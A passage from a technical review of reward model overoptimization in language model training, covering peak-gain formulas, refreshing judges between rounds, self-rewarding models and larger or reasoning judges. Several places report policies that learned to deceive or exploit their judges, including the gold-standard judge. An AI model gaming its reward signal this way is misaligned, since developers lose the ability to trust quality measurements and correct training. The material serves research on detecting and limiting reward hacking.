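The $\alpha$ term is the benefit of moving towards answers the judge prefers, and the $\beta$ term is the growing harm from the judge's errors. Both coefficients depend on the judge and the method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

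The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

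With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 20.1$, with a height of 5.0. The next table assumes that each round adds 5 to $d$, a reasonable simplification because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. The last column applies the fixed-share formula to the scores at the start and after the first two rounds.

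| Round | Distance $d$ | Gain under the 2022 formula | Gain under the fixed-share formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 15 | 4.84 | 4.77 |
| 4 | 20 | 5.02 | 4.99 |
| 6 | 30 | 4.49 | 5.12 |
| 8 | 40 | 3.11 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.10 | 5.15 |

The fixed-share formula predicts the height of the peak almost correctly and fits the first four rounds closely. After that, it predicts a plateau, but by round 10 the policy has lost nearly four fifths of its gain.

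Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping early is safer than stopping late. A policy that has moved $x$ times as far as the peak has a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the maximum gain, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. It has 85% of that gain halfway to the peak, 61% at twice the peak distance, and none at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. They propose a signal that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the criteria, and the developer measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the criteria are hidden. In every run, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The result is promising but comes from only four runs.

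### What a small improvement in the judge can do

In the reinforcement learning experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all the judges, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they got larger. A better judge therefore corresponds to a lower $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.2, moves the peak from $d = 20.1$ to 54.6 and more than doubles the best attainable gain, from 5.0 to 10.9. At $d = 54.6$, the policy trained against the weaker judge has lost everything it gained.

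The two judges produce much more similar gains early in training. The gains are 3.0 and 3.4 at $d = 5$, compared with 5.0 and 8.0 at $d = 20$, so a short trial would show only a small advantage for the better judge. If $d$ grows in proportion to steps, reaching the higher peak would take about 2.7 times as many steps, so only a developer who can train for that long would get the full benefit.

The same sensitivity makes the formula risky for forecasting. If a developer estimates $\beta$ as 0.25, give or take 10%, the peak could fall anywhere between $d = 14$ and $d = 31$, and its height between 3.8 and 7.0. The larger peaks also look implausible. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold-standard scores to a standard deviation of one, so a gain of 10.9 would put the policy's average answer almost 11 standard deviations above the starting average.

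The evidence for extrapolation is strongest for best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues also warn that both formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge. Some of the policies trained by Liu and colleagues improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then found a way to deceive the judges, and their gold-standard scores rose sharply. A smooth curve fitted to the early steps could not have predicted this rise.

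A developer also can't assume that a KL divergence that is safe for one method is safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to reach its peak and to fall from it, although its peak was higher. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold-standard score as stopping early. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

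### The same pattern in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tested seven strengths of the KL constraint. Win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With weak constraints, the best result often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

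The cause is slightly different here, because no judge scores new answers during training. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the training pairs, so it leaves the policy's other answers largely unconstrained. The researchers give an example with three possible answers, in which the first two each beat the other once. The DPO loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between those two and for one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has evaluated. Training in rounds samples and judges new answers, so it can correct some of these errors, but only if the judge evaluates the new answers correctly.

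The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. The two formulas differ after the peak. At twice the peak distance, the gain falls to zero under the best-of-$n$ formula but is still 61% of its peak value under the reinforcement learning formula. These experiments are stronger evidence that a peak exists than that either formula is correct.

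### A limit set by the KL budget and the comparisons

The 2022 formulas don't explain how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias address this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of them is relevant to any given prompt. The judge learns from $M$ comparisons, which someone chooses without knowing the answers' quality, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point. The average gain in true quality is then at most

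$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof handles each term in the minimum separately. For the $K$ term, it starts from a policy that chooses answers without any information about their quality, so the quality of its answers follows the normal distribution. Raising the average of that distribution by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so a budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For example, a budget of 2 allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a budget of 8 allows at most four.

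The half about $M$ is proved by counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The judge has no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. In the best case, the policy always gives the best relevant answer that appears in the comparisons. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Errors in the comparisons can't raise this limit.

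The researchers also show that the limit can nearly be reached. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair and choose from the resulting ranking. When $K$ and the amount of relevant data are large, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit.

Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. If the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires a logarithm four times as large, which means raising $1+2pM$ to its fourth power. If $M$ is 5,000 and $p$ is 1%, then $1+2pM$ is 101 and the limit is 3.0 standard deviations, which a KL budget above 4.6 can't raise. A limit of 6.1 would take about 5.2 billion comparisons and a KL budget of 18.5. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, the 90,000 comparisons behind each of Gao and colleagues' judges would allow a gain of only 4.9 standard deviations, which is another reason to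 distrust a forecast of 10.9.

The theory leaves out what the judge learned before it saw the comparisons. If $M$ is zero, the formula allows no gain, yet a prompted judge can improve a policy without any comparisons by using what it learned in pretraining. The formula suits a reward model that depends heavily on its preference data, but it doesn't give a reliable ceiling for a prompted judge.

It also describes a limit that stays flat, rather than falling, once $K$ exceeds the data term. In the proof that the limit is attainable, the judge's score for each answer is the best possible estimate of its quality given the comparisons, so maximizing the score can't lower average true quality. Real reward models, however, also score answers unlike any in their data, and can be confidently wrong about them. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$ to avoid overoptimization.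 That is sensible, but their theorem shows only that a larger budget brings little benefit, not how much harm it would do.

### How well the data law fits

To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, so more data also meant more prompts. A fixed policy generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each smaller judge chose the best answer from samples of up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest gold-standard gain at any sample size.

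For ten judges with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$, 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$, and 0.571 for $M$. For the two larger sizes with noise-free preferences, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted slightly better than $\log M$, and the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest judges.

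The two logarithmic curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. But they would lead to very different plans. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\log M$, doubling it would mean squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to a million. If it were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it would take a trillion comparisons.

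The experiment gives good evidence that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. It doesn't show what happens in training, because the researchers never updated a policy. They sampled answers from a fixed policy, then either chose among them or reweighted them to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. A trained policy can learn to write answers that would almost never appear in 8,192 samples from the fixed policy, including ones that exploit the judge.

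### When the judge or the starting policy changes

Both laws describe a single optimization run with one judge and one starting policy. If the developer retrains the judge on the policy's recent answers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may change, and an estimate of the peak from earlier rounds no longer applies. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated retraining by assuming that both coefficients stay the same, but they didn't test this. The 2026 law doesn't cover retraining, because it assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the answers' quality. A policy that has already trained against a judge produces better answers more often, so comparisons drawn from it break that assumption. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

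Resetting the reference policy can also hide how far the policy has moved in total. Many developers measure the KL divergence in each round from the latest policy, so the count starts again at zero. If the policy keeps moving in the same direction, $d$ adds up across rounds, but the KL divergence does not. Four rounds with a KL divergence of 2 each can therefore take the policy to a KL divergence of 32 from where it began, rather than 8. Each round would look cautious by itself, while the policy could already be well past its peak. A developer who resets the reference should also record the distance from the original policy.

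## Refreshing the judge between rounds

Between rounds, a developer can leave the judge frozen or refresh it by retraining the same kind of model on the policy's recent answers. The labels for those answers can come from outside the loop, such as from people, an answer key or a stronger model. The judge can also learn from its own verdicts, which is cheaper but adds no outside information.

### Why a judge goes out of date

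A trained judge learns to recognize the mistakes in its training data. As the policy improves, it makes fewer of those mistakes, and the judge has to detect others that were rare in that data.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and two groups of language models. The older, weaker models solved about 25% of the problems per attempt, and the newer, stronger ones about 45%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The researchers used three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and three training methods. For each judge and method, they trained one version on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models' answers, then tested both versions on both kinds of answers.

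Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, and judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers in eight of nine cases. Unfamiliar answers are evidently a problem in themselves, because if strong models' mistakes were simply harder to spot, the second group of judges should have found the weak models' answers easier. The drop was smaller for that group, which suggests that strong models' mistakes are also somewhat harder to spot.

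Switching the training data to strong models' answers made every judge more accurate on those answers. The gain reached 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge when it was trained with DPO on pairs of good and bad verdicts, but was small when judges only imitated good verdicts. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge on the new answers worked about as well as retraining from scratch.

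Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, so a refresh should ideally cover the prompts planned for the next round. Singh and colleagues didn't train a policy against these judges, so their results don't show how much a gain of 7.6 points would help in training. Judges could lose more accuracy during training, because the policy moves towards whatever its judge overrates.

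### Four rounds with new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested refreshing the judge in a complete training loop. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold-standard judge. In each round, the latest policy (410 million parameters) wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold-standard judge chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter judge and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations eight times.

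In the main comparisons, the policy started every round from its original state, so any improvement from one round to the next came from the judge.

With the first judge, the policy overoptimized severely, and its gold-standard score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even that far from the starting policy, including when each judge was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. In that case the fourth judge had no more data than the first, so the improvement must have come from the kind of answers in that data. A policy already trained against an earlier judge had written those answers, so they were closer to what the next policy would write.

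Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pooled judge had four times as much data as one trained only on the latest comparisons. When the researchers kept the total constant and drew equally from all rounds, the pooled judge did only slightly better. The advantage of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from having more data.

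For most methods, gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Some slowdown is likely whenever the pool of labels grows by the same amount each round, because the second batch doubles the pool but the fourth adds only a third. If refreshing the judge helps less each round, a developer can try a larger batch of labels before concluding that the judge can't improve further.

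Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the judges from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter judges, this worked little better than using the latest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier. Those policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The long optimization had reduced the variety of their answers. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's first and last weights improved steadily on average, but the worst runs didn't recover.

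Restarting the policy is safe but throws away the training already done. If the policy was expensive to train, a developer might prefer to go back to the last checkpoint before quality fell, though this experiment didn't test that.

These models are tiny by current standards. The small policy may not matter much, since Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected where quality peaked. The small judge is a bigger concern, because a 70-million-parameter model has very little knowledge before it is trained on the comparisons. Each batch can therefore change it a lot, whereas 1,000 labels would probably change a large judge less. The training also used a very weak KL penalty, which encourages overoptimization, and the labels came from a single model, whereas people often disagree. The value of fresh labels and the danger of continuing from a damaged policy are likely to carry over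 to larger models, but there is little reason to expect that the three-round limit will.

### Where repeated refreshing would end

Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later see. Let $\phi$ be the judge's parameters and $D(\phi)$ the distribution of prompts and answers that results from training a policy against that judge. A judge $\phi^*$ is stable if

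$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the judge's loss on prompt $x$ and answer $y$. In words, a stable judge is already the best of its kind on the answers it gives rise to, so another refresh would leave it unchanged.

Under certain conditions, repeated retraining provably converges to a unique stable judge, and the distance to it shrinks by a constant factor each time. One condition is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because slightly different scores can make a very different answer the best one. Each refresh could therefore remove one weakness in the judge while training leads the policy to exploit another.

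A stable judge can still be wrong. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, or the judge is too small to learn some distinction, refreshing it again in the same way won't help.

### Models that judge themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a frozen judge is a bottleneck and that having the model judge its own answers could remove it. Judging is itself a form of instruction following, so the model would get better at judging as it got better at following instructions. They believed this could raise the ceiling on self-improvement, although they expected the effect to level off eventually.

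"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging based on human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt, scored each answer out of 5 three times, and trained with DPO on the best and worst.

| | After fine-tuning | After one round of self-judging | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
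| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Both skills improved, but most of the improvement in judging came from outside data. Without the examples based on human rankings, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-judging added another 3.0. The test contained only 541 examples, so part of the smaller gain may be due to chance.

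The growth in length also makes the win rates harder to interpret, because evaluators tend to score longer answers higher. Raters in a small human evaluation preferred the later models, but those raters were the researchers themselves. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

These results don't show that the ceiling rose. The policy could have gained just as much while approaching the ceiling set by the first judge. Testing this would require training one policy with a frozen judge and another with an updated one until both stopped improving, and two rounds are too few for that.

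*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that such training levels off because the model is trained to answer but not to judge. The paper adds a step in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and learns to prefer the one it rates more accurate. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B with and without this step. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

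| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The self-rewarding model almost stopped improving in the fourth round, while the meta-rewarding one gained another four points. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the final scores were closer, at 27.3% and 29.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

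It isn't clear that better judging caused the difference. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of 170 pairs, and the final meta-rewarding model on 57.4%. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Both methods reached about 64% by round four, although meta-rewarding improved sooner.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds because it had developed a bias toward high scores. When the model compared two judgments, it initially preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round this rose to 98%. The judge's average score for answers from the unchanged original model also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, even though the answers had not improved. There were no outside labels to correct this bias.

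The ceiling doesn't rise automatically. In Chen and colleagues' later experiment, a model that graded its own answers was worse after three rounds than at the start.

### An experiment with exact measurements

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, studied the same loop in a system small enough to measure without sampling error. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, not language models, and the possible answers are the 4,096 sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight. A fixed formula, hidden from the judge, gives each sequence its true quality. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of all the sequences matches the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

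| How the judge changes | Final true quality | Match with the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges, scores averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset towards its original state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, plus occasional correction from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
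| Continually corrected towards the true values | 2.21 | 0.99 |

With constant updates, true quality rose once and then stopped, while the judge's average score for the policy's output kept rising. By the third iteration, the policy was producing almost the same output every time.

In the last row, a policy with an accurate judge reached 2.21, so the plateau near 1.6 can't be a limit of the policy or the task.

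The benefit of slower updates is harder to explain. The slowly updated judge led to a much better policy than the frozen judge did, even though its ranking of the sequences was slightly less accurate. That accuracy is measured over all 4,096 sequences, including many that the policy no longer produces, so it may not reflect what matters for training. The changing scores may also have moved the policy out of a poor solution. Sarr attributes the benefit to the extra time a slower judge gives the policy to explore before its output narrows.

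Some of the differences are weak evidence. Sarr tried several update schedules and reported the best, and one of the five runs with constant updates got stuck at an unusually poor solution, which lowered their average. The ordering may also change with language models, which have far more possible answers.

### Criteria written for the current answers

Several recent systems train the judge, or part of it, alongside the policy. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a judge with two parts. A generator reads all the answers the policy sampled for a prompt and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for them. A frozen verifier checks every answer against every criterion, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

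Training updates only the generator, using two rewards. The first favours criteria that separate the current answers. If a share $v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns $v(1-v)$, which is zero when every answer meets it and highest, at 0.25, when half of them do. This reward alone could favour a criterion that separates answers by something irrelevant, or one that prefers the worse half. The researchers therefore also use the criteria to score seven other answers to the same prompt, whose ranking they already know, and reward the generator when the scores match that ranking. These rankings provide the outside information, since the policy's new answers have no quality labels.

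To test whether the refresh mattered, the researchers trained a generator on the original policy's answers and used it to train the policy. They then trained the generator further on either the new policy's answers or the old ones. Training on the new answers made it a better judge, while more training on the old ones sometimes made it worse. Both generators received extra training, so the new answers must account for the difference.

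The policy also improved more on four tests of open-ended writing with the updated generator than with the earlier one. In that comparison, the updated generator had received more training as well as fresher answers, so the larger improvement can't be attributed to freshness alone.

The reward for separating the current answers improved accuracy more than the reward based on known rankings. Average accuracy on six tests of judging was 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the rankings and 52.7% without the reward for separating answers. The model apparently knew enough about quality to write mostly sensible criteria without the rankings, but the bias in the meta-rewarding experiment shows that this might not last over many rounds.

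A comparison of policies trained with different judges also supports adapting criteria to the current answers. Training with the 8-billion-parameter generator raised the policy's win rate on one test from 38.5% to 67.1%. Training with criteria written in advance by a 235-billion-parameter model raised it to 58.5%, and training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 35.2%, even though that reward model was more accurate than the generator on four of the six judging tests. Standard judging tests are therefore a poor guide to how useful a judge will be for training a particular policy.

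### Advice that adapts to the policy

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train a critic, a model that writes advice, and leave the scoring fixed. Their method, ECHO, trains agents in simulated environments such as an online shop or a science laboratory. The policy attempts a task and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the policy tries again once with each. If the score changes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

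$$\ln\frac{1.1 - s_0}{1.1 - s_1}.$$

The critic receives 5.6 times as much reward for an improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 as for one from 0.1 to 0.15, so it keeps learning when the policy is nearly perfect and only small gains remain. The new information in each round is whether the critic's advice worked.

| Policy | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
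| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

The scores are averages over four environments. A frozen critic was slightly worse than none, mainly because it did badly in the science laboratory. But it was apparently never trained to give advice, so the comparison doesn't show whether its advice went out of date or was never good. In the online shop, the policy with a frozen critic could improve quickly at first but slowed later, which suggests that the advice became less useful.

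Updating the critic can't correct mistakes in the scoring. Li and colleagues warn that the critic may learn to exploit any bias in the scores. ECHO can bring a policy closer to the limit set by its scoring without raising that limit.

### When old labels stop being true

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, refresh a judge of robot behaviour. At each moment of a robot's attempt at a task, the judge estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed. Its only training labels record whether earlier attempts succeeded. The judge learns to predict the actual outcome from the last moment of an attempt, and from every earlier moment it learns to predict its own estimate one step later. This gradually spreads information about the outcome back to the start of the attempt.

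The researchers' method, RLER, updates this judge on the policy's new attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. In tests with real robots, final success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed judge trained on the same accumulated attempts. Under unfamiliar conditions, the advantage was 15 to 20 points.

The amount of data was the same, so extra labels can't explain the gain. One likely reason is that the correct score changes as the policy improves. If the old policy succeeded 30% of the time after the robot picked up a bowl, and the new one succeeds 80% of the time, the correct score at that point has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. A judge trained on the old attempts would still learn to predict 0.3.

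When a judge predicts how an unfinished attempt will end, a developer should give recent data more weight, because the outcome depends on the policy that completes the attempt. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a finished answer was equally good whichever policy wrote it, so old comparisons stayed valid and pooling them helped.

### Restoring the old limit or raising it

Refreshing the judge can restore lost accuracy or add knowledge it never had. In the earlier filtering example, the judge favoured wrong answers on 10% of prompts, which limited accuracy to 90%.

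Now suppose the policy's mistakes on the remaining 90% become more convincing. The judge still passes 80% of correct answers there, but it passes 40% of wrong answers in the first round, 60% in the second and 80% from the third onwards. Accuracy on these prompts rises from 60% to 75% in the first round and to 80% in the second, then stops rising because the judge now passes right and wrong answers equally often. Meanwhile, the policy keeps getting worse on the other 10%.

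| Judge | Limit on the 90% of prompts | Limit on the other 10% | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80% | 0% | 72%, after a peak of 74.7% |
| Refreshed with labels that repeat its original mistake | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Refreshed with labels that are correct everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, refreshing the judge restores its original pass rates. This helps a lot, but the policy only reaches the 90% implied by the judge's original accuracy. Going higher requires labels that are correct where the judge was wrong, and a judge that can learn from those corrections.

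The policy must also still produce some correct answers on the misjudged prompts, and after three rounds only 15.8% of its answers to them are correct. Even if a refreshed judge doubles the odds of a correct answer every round, the policy needs three more rounds to return to the original 60%. Restarting the policy would avoid this delay, which fits the difficulty Wolf and colleagues had in rescuing damaged policies.

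In their experiment, the gold-standard judge both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so the labels were correct by definition, unlike real labels. If a developer always gets labels from the same AI model, each refresh trains the judge to reproduce that model's verdicts on newer answers, along with its blind spots. More refreshes can raise the ceiling towards what the labelling model's verdicts allow, but no further.

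A model that judges its own outputs has even less to draw on. It might still correct some errors by applying information it has learned but doesn't yet use when judging. But if it has learned something false, its verdicts will tend to confirm the mistake.

A developer can test which kind of improvement a refresh has brought by keeping labelled pairs of answers from both the original policy and the current one, and comparing the old and refreshed judges on them. The labels should come from a more reliable source than the one that trained the judge. If the refreshed judge improves only on the current pairs, it has probably just caught up with the policy. If it also correctly judges original pairs that the old judge got wrong, it has learned something new, and the ceiling may be higher. For example, some of the judges that Singh and colleagues trained on strong models' answers were better at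 judging weak models' answers than judges trained on the weak models' answers.

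## Which changes to a judge raise the ceiling

Upgrading a judge means replacing it with one that can recognize mistakes the old one couldn't. A developer can choose a larger model, let the judge reason before it scores, write criteria for it, combine several judges, or supply reference answers.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu and colleagues compared several of these upgrades in one setup. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, their gold-standard judge. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The researchers trained these to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They then used the judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies.

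Policies trained with larger non-reasoning judges peaked higher and later, so size raised the ceiling. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that larger judges add more in a single round of filtering. But larger judges didn't prevent overoptimization. By the end of training, most policies got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold-standard judge rated them well below their peak.

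The gold-standard score kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the score still fell eventually, but it peaked higher and fell less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The table compares some of the judges. Agreement is measured against gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of 738 examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

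| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Severe overoptimization |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
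| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges have an agreement of about 86, yet they led to three different outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the policies trained with it had lower gold-standard scores.

The judge that learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did no better than the non-reasoning judges, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The length of the reasoning also seems to matter, although the short-reasoning judge had fewer training examples (125,000, versus about 165,000 for the other two), which may account for part of its poor result. Reasoning judges also did better than non-reasoning ones when the judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them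 one at a time.

However, the policies with the highest gold-standard scores were the ones that had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge too. A falling gold-standard score is good evidence that training has gone too far, but a rising score can come from better answers or from a weakness that both judges share. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and may well have picked up its weaknesses, so any ceiling measured with a gold-standard judge could be too high. A second AI judge may not reveal the problem, since one of these policies also did very well when GPT-4.1 graded it on a public benchmark. Human ratings and tasks with checkable answers are safer evidence.

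The experiment therefore does not establish how much reasoning judges raise true quality. It does show that they pass on the gold-standard judge's preferences much more faithfully than one would expect from their agreement scores.

### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor guide

Training pushes a policy toward answers its judge wrongly accepts, so a random test sample can understate the gap between two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two judges on answers from an untrained policy, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. The weaker judge, gpt-4o-mini, wrongly marked 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria as satisfied, compared with about 5% in both subjects for gpt-oss-120b, so it made two to four times as many of these errors. During training, it made about seven times as many, by a stricter definition of error.

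A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose someone writes that their presentation went terribly, and the judge prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct on a test, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points without showing any sympathy.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers compared two judges that reason in writing, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three standard tests. They used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, although both received steadily higher rewards. Gemini 3 Pro checked the judges' reasoning against reference explanations and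 found poor reasons behind 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, depending on the test, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

That comparison covers only one pair of judges, and Gemini also wrote the reference explanations. But a result from Lai and colleagues is consistent with what Liu and colleagues saw in judges that never had the gold-standard reasoning. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct verdicts alone, the share of correct verdicts with poor reasons rose from 40% to 47% on one test. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, the share fell to 29%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 75.5% and 76.3%. Judges trained the second way also produced better policies.

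In these tests, models usually gave better reasons when they reasoned at greater length. GPT-5, for example, gave fewer poor reasons, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more.

### Scores that barely differ

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a judge puts in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the distance matters too. The paper measures it by reward variance, which is the variance of a judge's scores across the answers the current policy is likely to give.

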